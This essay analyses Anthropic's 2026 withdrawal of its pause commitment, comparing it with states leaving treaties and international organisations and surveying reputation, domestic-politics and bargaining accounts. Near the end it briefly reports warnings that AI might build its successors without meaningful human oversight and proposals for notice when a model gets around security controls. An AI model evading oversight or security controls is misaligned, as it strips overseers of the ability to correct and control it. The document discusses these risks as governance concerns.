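The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the fullest case against Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that people relied on the pause commitment, that Anthropic benefited from their reliance, and that breaking it has made it harder for people to trust Anthropic in the future and for companies and governments to trust one another. He doesn't think Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would, but he thinks a company that breaks a promise for good reasons must still face consequences for breaking it.

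There is some evidence that people relied on Anthropic's policy. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. When a sceptic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the sceptic could not have read it. Hubinger has since maintained that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argues that the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. If he is right, Anthropic benefited from a demanding promise before it had given up much to keep it.

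Mowshowitz also sees a pattern. Many people had earlier believed that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and when its models did, they heard that the company had never promised not to. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that, as far as he can recall, whenever an AI company promises to do something safe and expensive later, it reneges "as soon as the bill comes due". On this view, a promise that a company drops once it begins to bind was never a constraint. Mowshowitz concludes that people who trusted such commitments should "lose Bayes points", meaning that their predictions have done badly and they should trust their judgement less. He wants Anthropic's staff to stop saying that the company is "committed" to things and to say instead that it intends to do them.

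The critics also apply the argument to other companies. Mowshowitz asks why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer that the developer that seemed most committed to safety has admitted that even it cannot be trusted to hold back, and that its new policy amounts to an admission that voluntary commitments do not work. Anthropic says it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, but Hashim thinks "will not" would be more accurate. Voluntary pauses were meant to build political support for binding rules, and he hopes their failure will do so instead.

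The claim that the promise never constrained Anthropic is overstated. Mowshowitz himself credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, which took money and effort. In Guzman's terms, the withdrawal suggests an upper limit on what the company would give up, and that limit was well above zero. The critics have a stronger case that the limit was lower than many of Anthropic's supporters believed.

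The critics' conclusion about Anthropic is also in tension with their conclusion about the industry. If Anthropic was the company most willing to make sacrifices and it still withdrew, the pressure may be more than any company would bear. That is a good reason to discount every company's pause promises, but it also means that a reliable company would probably have withdrawn, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular. The evidence can support some of both conclusions, but the more irresistible pressure explains the withdrawal, the less reason there is to attribute it to bad character. This may not matter much to a government deciding whether to rely on voluntary promises, since either explanation is a reason to want something firmer.

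### What later sacrifices can show

Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. He also puts more hope in a company taking a stand now than in one promising to take a stand later, which is close to Fearon's distinction between sinking costs and tying hands.

Anthropic has made some sacrifices of this sort. Six weeks after it dropped the pause commitment, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because it could carry out cyberattacks. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare first. This decision and the November release pause cost the company some revenue, or at least delayed it, so they are better evidence than a new promise would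 be. The November pause is probably too short to meet Mowshowitz's test, however.

A sacrifice is weaker evidence when the company had other reasons to make it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models and slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented this as the company doing what it had always said it would. Helen Toner, a former board member, called the pause a positive sign. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom and thought the effort legitimate, told Axios that without a pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. If so, the pause was partly in OpenAI's own interest, and on Guzman's theory the company should get less credit for it. OpenAI said at the same time that it was rewriting its framework, so observers could not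 yet know whether the next version would require a similar pause.

### Whether an open exit earns credit for honesty

Helfer's argument about open exit can also be made about companies. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic showed more integrity by breaking the commitment openly, in advance, than it would have by breaking it silently later, and he thanks the company for doing so. He still thinks it must bear the consequences.

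The last row of the table shows a case in which the honesty of withdrawing openly outweighs the broken promise. Suppose that 20% of reliable companies withdraw openly but only 10% of unreliable ones do, because most unreliable companies leave the promise in place and ignore it. An open withdrawal then raises confidence that the company is reliable from 70% to 82%. This is realistic only if unreliable companies expect to break the promise quietly without being caught. With pause commitments they often could, because the company runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. If outsiders could easily detect a breach, an unreliable company would have more reason to withdraw openly, and doing so would be much weaker evidence of honesty.

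An observer could reasonably think that Anthropic was honest about leaving but had been careless about what it let people believe before. Drake Thomas, an employee who supports the new policy, says that staff could read early discussion of something like it by January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it. He also concedes that the company's tone, much of the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they now look. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism.

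The reply also fails to separate two meanings of "reliable". A company can be truthful about its plans without being willing to sacrifice much for them. Open withdrawal is evidence that a company is truthful, but also that it is unwilling to make such sacrifices. On Downs and Jones's account, a company can have a separate reputation for each quality, so observers could believe its risk reports more than before and its promises to stop less. A government that wants information about dangerous models could then be fairly content with Anthropic, but one that wants a guarantee of restraint would not be.

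### Whether the escape clause had already lowered expectations

An observer who had read the escape clause that Anthropic widened in October 2024 should have expected even a reliable company to loosen its commitment under competition. This case roughly matches the third row of the table, where confidence falls to 61% rather than 44%. In Guzman's theory, likewise, a defection that everyone expects does no damage.

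The reply is more convincing for careful readers of the policy than for others. Mowshowitz quotes the clause and grants that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change course, but he says the clause read like a provision for emergencies. Employees who described the policy as binding did not usually mention the clause. Anthropic also removed the general promise in 2026 instead of invoking the clause, a step that a reliable company would presumably take less readily.

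An escape clause also makes a promise less valuable from the start. If people had understood Anthropic's escape clause, the company would have lost less trust in 2026 because it would have gained less in 2023 and 2024. It is hard to win support on a firm reading of a promise and then defend withdrawing from it on a loose one.

### Who should lose trust

According to the signaling account, a withdrawal reveals something lasting about a company, so everyone who learns of it will trust the company less, including those to whom it promised nothing. A government that never relied on Anthropic's framework has seen the same evidence as an employee who took a job because of it. The employee may be angrier, but has no better reason than the government to change their prediction of what the company will do.

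Research on states gives some support for expecting this wider reaction. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that scholars underestimate the costs of a damaged reputation when they count only the future treaties a violator is shut out of. A state that breaks a security commitment also alarms onlookers, who may form alliances against it, build up weapons or refuse informal cooperation. He says, for example, that Soviet violations of wartime agreements with the Allies helped cement an alliance system favourable to the United States. However, his cases are violations rather than lawful exits, and onlookers may well find an open exit less threatening.

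The loss of trust should also be uneven. Downs and Jones would expect it mainly in promises that competition makes hard to keep, such as a promise to delay a model, and hardly at all in a contract to supply software. People who never believed the pause commitment should change their minds least. Yudkowsky says he never had faith in it, so he learned little from its removal.

The prediction about onlookers best separates this account from its rivals. If only the people who relied on a promise turn away from the party that withdrew, they may be reacting to their own loss rather than to anything they learned about the party's character. Treaties allow a cleaner comparison than company frameworks because a state that leaves a treaty had made promises to the other members but not to states outside it.

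## The view that withdrawal reflects internal politics and outside pressure

Australia was not a party to the nuclear agreement with Iran when the United States left it in 2018. Its prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, said he regretted the decision but noted that President Trump had "foreshadowed that, for a long time". Schmidt quotes him in *Damaged Relations*, a study of how leaving a treaty affects later cooperation, to show how calmly non-members can react. Turnbull could have predicted the exit from the result of the 2016 election, so he learned little from it about whether the United States keeps its word. The domestic-politics account holds that observers of many withdrawals similarly learn who is in charge or what pressure the party is under, which they often knew already.

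### New governments and old promises

The most sceptical version of the account comes from the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, whose 2005 book treated international law as a product of states' interests and power. In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, Posner and Goldsmith (2021) maintain that the book has aged well. If they are right, states cooperate while it suits them, cooperation decays when their interests shift, and formal exit is a by-product of that decay. Schmidt tests two predictions of this argument, that cooperation should start to fall before a state announces its exit and that the exit itself should do no further damage.

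Interests can shift when a new leader takes office. Schmidt cites Julia Gray and Jeffrey Kucik, who argue that new leaders bring new preferences, which change their countries' compliance with treaties. Bohmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, similarly expects ratification to become less likely when a leader who supported an agreement gives way to one who relies on different social groups. However, McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, found that a democracy's trade stays fairly constant whether or not its leader changes. But thousands of firms carry on that trade, while a president can often end a treaty membership with one notice.

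Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, uses this point to object to Guzman, who treats a state as a single long-lived actor with one record. She argues that governments make the decisions and that observers can easily see when a government changes. If observers expect the new government to behave differently, they learn less from the old one's conduct. She adds that a government near the end of its term has less reason to protect a reputation that its successors will inherit.

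How much this excuses depends on what observers blame. Brewster's example is the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. Observers who blamed that administration's views could forgive the United States soon after voters replaced it. If they blamed the range of policies that American voters will accept, they would want to see several moderate governments first. If they blamed the freedom the American system gives a president in wartime, only a constitutional change or a long record of restraint would reassure them. By this reasoning, trust should sometimes recover quickly, but the evidence on treaty exits suggests the damage outlasts a change of leader.

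The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, under Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under Trump, returned under Biden, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. An observer could correctly attribute each exit to the president of the day, but would still be unwise to count on American membership lasting.

The fact that an exit was expected is also a weaker defence than Turnbull's remark suggests. People who expected it because they already thought the state unreliable have lost as much trust as those who were surprised, but they lost it earlier. The exit is uninformative about the state's character only if they predicted it for another reason, such as an election. Partners can also react to an exit even when they learn nothing new from it. According to Schmidt, NATO members knew that France intended to leave the alliance's agreement on the status of forces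 in 1966, but they were still angry and tried to punish France.

### Whether voters reward withdrawal

When Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he said he represented Pittsburgh, not Paris. Friedhoff and Goldsmith, in *Despite US Withdrawal from Paris Agreement, Majority Still Supports It*, note that he was keeping a long-standing campaign promise, but that most Americans disagreed with him. A leader can evidently have a domestic reason to withdraw even when most of the public disagrees.

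von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, measured how much a leader stands to gain, in four survey experiments on Americans. Just before the 2020 election, they asked people whether the United States should stay in international organisations that sometimes fall short. About 65% wanted to remain and 35% to withdraw. In two of the experiments, 1,824 respondents then chose between invented presidential candidates whose policies and backgrounds varied at random. A candidate who favoured withdrawal gained about 5 points among Republicans, but lost 6 to 10 among Democrats and 4 to 5 among independents. Averaged over everyone, the position made no difference or cost support. The Republican gain was also somewhat fragile, since in one version it shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers checked for inattentive respondents.

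The other two experiments tested whether a good reason increases support for withdrawal. In 2018, respondents read about an economic organisation that had disappointed the United States, and some also read a sentence saying that the organisation harmed national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much. Support for withdrawal was 12% among those who saw no reason and 25% among those who saw one. In 2020, respondents read a speech by a candidate who boasted of leaving NATO and two other organisations. Adding that these organisations did not advance American interests raised approval of the policy by about 6%, with most of the increase coming from independents.

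The researchers also tested a deliberately weak reason, that the organisations' headquarters needed to move. The national-interest reason clearly beat it on only one of four measures, so part of the effect may come from hearing any reason. The experiments suggest that withdrawal can please a leader's base and win over some undecided voters if the leader explains it well, but not that it wins elections.

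Some withdrawals have a more direct mandate from voters. *The Mass Politics of International Disintegration* (Walter, 2019) lists six referendums between 2014 and 2016 on leaving or overriding an international agreement, at least as many as in the previous four decades. The best known is the British vote to leave the European Union. Business lobbying does not easily explain that vote, since *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* (Weyrauch, 2021) cites a poll of 773 members of the Confederation of British Industry in which 80% preferred to remain and 5% to leave. In the formal model in *Why Exit from International Agreements?* (Melnick, 2023), candidates who are bad at making policy struggle to compensate the people who lose from globalisation, and can propose exit instead.

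Voters' opinions can also follow the leader's decision. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) summarises a working paper by Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate. In early January 2025, they showed Americans expert forecasts that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, that it would stay, or that nobody could be sure. People who read that it would leave supported the agreement less, and the effect was largest among Republicans. After Trump announced the exit on 20 January, the researchers surveyed some of the same people again and found that Republican support had fallen by 9.3 points. This second comparison has no control group, so other events of those weeks may have contributed to the fall. The experiment still suggests that a leader who cites public opinion as a reason for leaving may have helped to shape that opinion.

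Arias and Bassan-Nygate ran a second survey in Argentina. Reading that Argentina itself might leave made respondents less supportive of the Paris Agreement, while news of the American exit had little effect. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people each in China and the United States for *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*. People cared what other countries contributed, but other countries' failures were unlikely to turn them against the agreement. Both findings fit the idea that foreigners treat an exit as another country's internal business. But people can still support a treaty while losing trust in a country that leaves it, and the Argentine survey measured attitudes to the climate, the agreement and international law, not trust in the United States.

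### Why populism is a poor predictor

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, three or four a year, and found no systematic link with either populism or nationalism. If withdrawal came mainly from that kind of politics, populist and nationalist governments should account for most withdrawals. Nationalist governments are far more common than withdrawals, and many never leave any organisation. In the United States, Republican voters are much more in favour of leaving than Democratic ones (42% against 4% in the 2018 experiment), yet by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's count Democratic administrations have left seven organisations since 1945 and Republican ones six.

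A country is more likely to leave when its preferences have diverged from those of the other members. This is roughly what Goldsmith and Posner would expect, though the other members' preferences may be the ones that changed. Divergence alone would predict too many withdrawals, since, as Weyrauch points out, countries usually stay even when their preferences have diverged. He suggests that governments hold back when they expect opposition at home, such as a coalition partner who may veto an exit. But he also notes a rival theory that coalitions act more boldly because the partners can share the blame, so it is not obvious in advance whether domestic politics will make withdrawal more or less likely.

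The conference paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that single exits often reflect only the politics and preferences of the leaving country. But if almost any exit can be explained this way afterwards, observers should want independent evidence of the pressure before they accept it as an excuse, whether a country or a company is leaving.

### The pressures on an AI company

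Companies do not hold elections, and Anthropic did not change leaders either. Amodei was chief executive both when the company made its pause commitment and when it withdrew, and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped originate this kind of policy. Brewster's best argument, that observers should not hold a new government to the old one's record, therefore does not apply. The domestic-politics account can excuse Anthropic only by pointing to outside pressure.

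Investors are an obvious source of outside pressure, because they invested for growth and a promise that could oblige the company to stop puts that growth at risk. The effect of a planned share offering is less clear. Brewster's point about governments nearing the end of their terms suggests that founders and staff who are about to sell shares might care less about the company's reputation years from now. But buyers will want to know whether they can believe what the company tells them, which gives it a reason to avoid looking unreliable just before a sale.

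Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust are more like Weyrauch's coalition partners. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trustees, so it could have refused. The directors may have approved the changes because they were under the same pressure as the managers, or because they agreed with the managers. Employees can push either way, since those who joined because of a safety promise may also own shares that would lose value in a long pause. Customers mostly want good models and uninterrupted service, and can switch to a rival that provides them.

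The same argument applies to outside pressure from rivals and governments. If competitors speed up, or the government declines to regulate them, the company gives up more by keeping its promise, even if it values its word as much as before.

### What is known about February 2026

Competition is the best-documented pressure, because Anthropic based its public case for the change on it. Jared Kaplan also told Transformer that a company that stopped alone would lose the credibility to talk about the risks, and that the treaty or legislation Anthropic had hoped for had not come about. In the same week, OpenAI raised $110 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon, at a valuation of $730 billion.

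Not all of the company's reasons concerned pressure. Karnofsky also thought the old goals were too ambitious to be useful, and compared them to the goal of a world record for a runner who would do better aiming for a personal best. A company without rivals could have changed its mind about what works in the same way.

The evidence for financial pressure is weaker. Transformer reported that week that current and former employees with at least a year's service could sell up to $6 billion in Anthropic shares. Many people at the company therefore had a great deal to lose from a setback, but this does not show that investors or employees with shares asked for the new policy. Neither Kaplan nor Karnofsky gave that as a reason in the newsletter's account. A company of this size is seldom far from a funding round or a share sale, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection. The planned share offering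 is weaker evidence still, because the amended filing that discusses the policy dates from November, almost nine months later.

The connection between Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its new safety policy is not well documented, although the dispute itself is. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5pm on Friday 27 February to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude. If it refused, he might label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The Financial Times reported that the government was also considering ending all its agreements with Anthropic. Amodei refused on Thursday 26 February, two days after the company published the policy.

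The facts fit poorly with reading the policy as a concession to the government. The Pentagon's demand concerned how the military could use Claude, not whether Anthropic would pause, and Anthropic had been working on the rewrite for about a year. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's main demand in the same week as the policy change, which is unlikely behavior for a company trying to placate the Pentagon. It is more plausible, though still an inference, that Anthropic may have felt less able to pause because the government was threatening its business and xAI had just agreed to supply its Grok model for classified systems.

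Washington's reluctance to regulate mattered more directly, since Kaplan himself cited the lack of legislation. The public did not clearly support that reluctance. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 6,799 likely voters in ten swing House districts and eight states. When asked to choose between a ban on AI development and no regulation, 62% of voters in the House districts preferred the ban and 20% preferred no regulation. The poll is weaker evidence because an advocacy group ran it and the choice was so stark, but most respondents favoured guardrails when they had that option. As with the Paris Agreement in 2017, political pressure on the commitment did not necessarily come from the public.

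### How much a shared shock excuses

Suppose competition puts heavy pressure on every company, so that 50% of reliable companies and 70% of unreliable ones withdraw. Consider 100 companies, each of which an observer is 70% confident is reliable. Of the 70 expected to be reliable, 35 withdraw, and of the other 30, 21 do. Reliable companies make up 35 of the 56 that withdraw, so by Bayes' rule the observer's confidence in a company that withdraws falls only to about 63%, compared with 44% when the withdrawal rates were 20% and 60%.

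The same shock makes staying stronger evidence of reliability. Of the 44 companies that keep their promise, 35 are reliable, so confidence in the reliability of a company that stays rises to about 80%. Defenders of a company that left contradict themselves if they say the pressure was overwhelming but give no credit to rivals that resisted it.

Observers often don't know how strong the pressure was. If they think the two pairs of rates are equally likely, and that reliable and unreliable companies face the same pressure, they should average the rates. That gives withdrawal rates of 35% for reliable companies and 65% for unreliable ones, and confidence that the company is reliable falls to about 56%. Evidence of pressure therefore helps a company that withdraws, which gives any such company an incentive to exaggerate the pressure. Observers should give more weight to a rival's published plans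 or a government's written threat than to the company's own account of the pressure it faced.

Anthropic's later conduct is also some evidence for this view. It paused part of its training in the summer and its releases in November, while its rivals were still competing. If no reliable company could have borne a pause in February, it is a little surprising that Anthropic could bear two by the end of the year. However, the later pauses were short and Anthropic set their terms, so they were probably easier to bear than keeping the old promise might have been.

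### Where the defence runs out

Pressure is a better excuse when nobody could have foreseen it. A government that signs a treaty may not know that voters will replace it two years later with a party that opposes the treaty. An AI company that promises to pause knows that it has competitors, and that a pause matters most when they are close behind. Competition was a normal condition for Anthropic's promise, though the company may not have foreseen how fast the others would move or how little governments would do. A company that yields to predictable pressure has shown how much pressure it takes to make it break a promise.

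Pressure on a company may also last longer than pressure on a government. A state can regain trust after an election removes the people who broke the promise, but Anthropic still has competitors, and the people who made the decision are still there. An observer who accepts that competition caused the withdrawal should therefore expect it to threaten the next promise too, unless competition weakens.

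A law or agreement that bound every developer would weaken competition as an excuse for withdrawing. Anthropic still promises to delay if its competitors all contain the risk, which offers a test. If competition was the real obstacle, the company should delay once that condition is met. Finding another reason not to would make the excuse look much weaker in retrospect.

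## The view that withdrawal is a bargaining move, and whether new agreements follow

On the bargaining account, a party leaves, or threatens to, because asking for different terms has failed. Anthropic's promise to delay if its competitors all contain the risk roughly fits this account, since it also sets terms for those competitors.

### Exit, voice and brinkmanship

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them put up with more before they leave.

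Governments that are unhappy with an international organization mostly work within it. They argue, vote, strike backroom deals and use whatever flexibility the rules allow. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that a government often leaves after these methods have failed, which forces the other members to choose between changing the rules and carrying on without it.

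They expect this from governments whose preferences have drifted away from everyone else's, because such governments have more to complain about and fewer allies to help them change the rules from inside. They also expect it from governments that are losing power, which have a reason to act soon because their threat will count for less later. A rising power can wait and negotiate from a stronger position.

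Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) says that states wouldn't use withdrawal as a bargaining move unless leaving harmed both the state that left and the members that remained. Members who would lose nothing from a state's exit have no reason to offer it concessions. Other members also soon stop believing a government that threatens to leave every year.

### What a century of exits shows

The evidence for the account comes mainly from the two scholars' dataset, which covers 198 countries and 534 international organisations from 1914 to 2022. Of its 488 exits, 387 are withdrawals and 101 are suspensions, in which an organisation shuts a member out. Almost 70% of the suspensions followed coups, seriously irregular elections or other retreats from democracy and human rights. Governments of 127 countries have withdrawn from at least one organisation, but only 90 organisations have lost a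 member this way.

Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, a guide by the same scholars, reports that two-thirds of withdrawals are motivated by a wish to negotiate change. About 90% of threats to withdraw are not carried out, and about half of the countries that do withdraw later return. A government that only wanted to escape its obligations would be less likely to stop at a threat or to return after leaving.

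These figures support the account less strongly than they appear to. A government may drop a threat because it got what it wanted, but also because it was bluffing or lost office. The United States took back its first notice to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) because Joe Biden had replaced Donald Trump, not because the organisation had offered new terms. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that countries return when the organisation changes or when politics at home changes, and a return that follows a change at home is better evidence for the domestic-politics account. Motives are also hard to establish, since a government that leaves to please its voters can still say that it wanted reform.

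The 90% figure also fits poorly with a count of threats and exits at regional organisations. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) found more than 120 threats to leave such bodies since 1945, and more than 50 actual exits. If governments carried out only a tenth of those threats, about 12 of the exits followed a threat and about 40 came without one, which would be a strange way to bargain. Alternatively, governments may carry out far more of their threats against regional bodies, or the two teams may count threats differently. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas qualify their figure with the words "by some calculations".

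The dataset also leaves out the cases most like an AI company's promise. It covers only organisations with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat, so it excludes the Paris climate agreement, the G7, arms control treaties such as New START and investment treaties between two countries. Ecuador and Indonesia ended investment treaties and obtained some new negotiations afterwards. But the desire for reform was seldom enough on its own to make them leave. Exit became attractive when it was also popular enough at home to make up for the damage abroad.

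### How the United States changed the price of post

The clearest success for the bargaining account concerns international parcels. The post office that collects postage on a small package sent abroad pays the one that delivers it. The Universal Postal Union sets these payments, and it let developing countries, including China, pay less. An Amazon executive testified in 2015 that sending a one-pound parcel to New York cost nearly $6.00 from South Carolina and $3.66 from Beijing. The American government estimated that the system cost American carriers between $300 million and $500 million a year.

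Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Victory at the Universal Postal Union* (2019) describes the dispute from the American side. The United States first tried ordinary diplomacy and, when that failed, gave the required one year's notice of withdrawal on 17 October 2018. The letter was conditional; according to Universal Postal Union's *UPU member countries reach unanimous agreement on postal remuneration rates*, the United States stated that it would stay if the members found a solution on rates.

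One of the union's governing bodies then fast-tracked the discussions, and in June 2019 the members voted to hold an extraordinary congress, only the third in the union's history. It met on 24 and 25 September, about three weeks before the American exit was due to take effect. The United States wanted every country to be free to set its own rates immediately, but the congress rejected this by 78 votes to 57. It then agreed unanimously that countries meeting certain requirements, including more than 75,000 tonnes of incoming letter post in 2018, could set their own rates from July 2020. The United States qualified and withdrew its notice.

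Heritage, a conservative think tank, presents this as proof that threats to leave international bodies can work. The claim is fair in this case, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The United States had one complaint, which money could settle. It handled about half the world's mail, so the other members had a lot to lose. The notice period gave everyone a deadline, and the compromise protected poor countries with little mail, so most members could accept it at little cost.

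Threats to leave have been less effective at changing an organisation's central policy. In 1959, when members of the International Whaling Commission were quarrelling over quotas, Britain and Japan dropped their threats to leave after the commission adjusted its policies. The Netherlands left anyway, returned in 1962 after further reforms, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. But members can compromise on a quota much more easily than on a ban. After the commission banned commercial whaling in 1982, Japan tried for decades to negotiate a change, failed, and left in 2018.

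### UNESCO and the limits of the method

The United States has already left and rejoined UNESCO twice. The second exit suggests that withdrawal is not an efficient way to bargain, because one round should otherwise have been enough.

The Reagan administration decided in 1983 to leave UNESCO. When the United States returned in 2003, it acknowledged that UNESCO had cut its budget and overhauled its hiring. But the Bush administration also wanted international support for the Iraq war and the "war on terror", and UNESCO's hiring rules alone probably would not have brought it back. The first Trump administration left in 2018, citing bias against Israel among other complaints. The Biden administration returned in 2023, citing better management and finances. It also returned because it did not want China setting global standards in its absence.

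The organisation changed in the direction the United States wanted, so exit may have had some effect. However, the United States took twenty years to return the first time, and both times it returned under a new president who had his own reasons for doing so. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that exit alone rarely triggers deep reform.

The two scholars who developed the bargaining account do not apply it to every exit. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. The list included the United Nations University, which the United States could not leave because it has no member states. By the scholars' count, only six of the bodies were formal intergovernmental organisations, and most of those were small. They read the choice as an appeal to voters who wanted to see the government act against waste and "woke" policies.

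### Whether exit leads to reform

*Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (Schmidt, 2024) is the broadest test of how withdrawal affects treaty reform. Schmidt built a panel of treaties from United Nations records and used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the number of reforms in treaties that a state left with the change over the same period in treaties that no state left. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between the two changes is the effect of withdrawal.

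He found two opposing effects. When a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members reform it more, because they have to adjust it to keep cooperation going. Similar treaties with comparable memberships get fewer reforms, because the withdrawal has soured relations between the departing state and the countries it must negotiate with elsewhere. The second effect is larger, so on balance withdrawal slows the making of international law.

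This weakens any defense of an exit that relies on the reform that came after it, because the reform is easier to see than the agreements that countries failed to reach elsewhere. Counting reforms also doesn't show whose terms they followed. Members might repair a treaty in a way that suits the country that left, or they might use its absence to make changes it had been blocking.

Panke and colleagues examined the second possibility among regional organisations. Their case studies suggest that threats to leave and actual exits often strengthen the organisation. The pressure of a departure mattered, but so did outside events and how power and preferences were distributed among the members. Because the studies were exploratory and covered selected cases, they cannot show how often this strengthening happens.

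The WHO may be a recent example of a withdrawal followed by a new agreement. After the United States moved to leave, the other members agreed a pandemic treaty. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that the members could have agreed a treaty of such scope if the United States had taken part, although the treaty covers less of the world without it and the WHO has lost American money and expertise. AI companies can't copy this very well. A treaty on sharing information about outbreaks is useful without one large country, but an agreement among careful AI developers to slow down does much less good if the developer that stayed out keeps going.

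### Who was on the other side of the table

In its postal threat, the United States made a demand of a specific party, set a deadline and promised to stay if the demand was met. Anthropic's withdrawal in February 2026 had almost none of these features. The company gave nobody time to make an offer and did not say it would restore the old promise in return for anything in particular.

Anthropic also had little to threaten with. When the United States prepared to leave the postal union, 191 other countries faced disruption to their mail. Anthropic's rivals lost nothing when it dropped its pause commitment, except perhaps the chance to catch up if Anthropic ever paused. The public lost some protection, but it cannot negotiate with a company. A government could have offered to regulate every developer, which Anthropic wanted, but the company did not make its old promise conditional on that regulation.

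The three drivers only partly fit Anthropic's case. Anthropic had tried voice, without getting the legislation or treaty it hoped for. It was arguably also an outlier, since Washington had moved away from regulation while the company still wanted rules. But it was not declining. Six weeks later it announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found security flaws hidden in widely used software for nearly two decades. On this theory, a company gaining strength should have kept its old position and waited.

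A better case for seeing version 3.0 as a bargaining move rests on its conditional promise rather than on the withdrawal. Suppose two companies each decide whether to hold back a dangerous model or release it. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both release. If only one releases, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If Anthropic promises to hold back whatever its rival does, the rival scores 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back, so it releases. If Anthropic instead promises to hold back only when the rival does, the rival scores 1 by releasing and 3 by holding back, so it holds back. The promise therefore gives a self-interested rival a reason to be careful only if it is conditional.

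This is a serious argument for replacing the first kind of promise with the second, but it depends on three conditions. The rival must prefer joint restraint to a race, which is uncertain. Each company must be able to see what the other is doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack information about competitors. The rival must also believe that Anthropic would keep its word, and the withdrawal gave rivals a reason to doubt that.

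The promise's condition is even harder to meet when there are several competitors, because every one with a highly capable model must have contained the risk. If there are four such competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The old escape clause also made Anthropic's restraint depend on its rivals, and the company could have advertised that clause to them as an offer.

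### From version 3.0 to the proposals for joint pacing

Even so, the companies discussed joint restraint more seriously after February. Anthropic had not asked anyone to sign up to Version 3.0's recommendations to the industry. On 4 June, it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. At the same time, it disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

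On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself.

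In September, OpenAI called for its industry to adopt shared standards on "when development should slow or stop", and Altman asked the UN Security Council for common standards. The company also wanted Congress to legislate before adjourning. Its requests, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, included common testing procedures, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and compulsory tests of a model's alignment before release.

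Governments then produced two agreements of their own. On 29 September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the government's name for all AI, according to a November 2026 note by the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

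The most ambitious proposal came on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, presented limits on superintelligence as a way to keep people in charge. They proposed that developers should accept "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026) quotes both principles in full.

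The second principle resembles the promise Anthropic had removed nine months earlier, but it would apply to everyone. Because Anthropic announced its pause in releases on the same day, neither company can have been replying to the other's announcement, although each may have known the other's plans.

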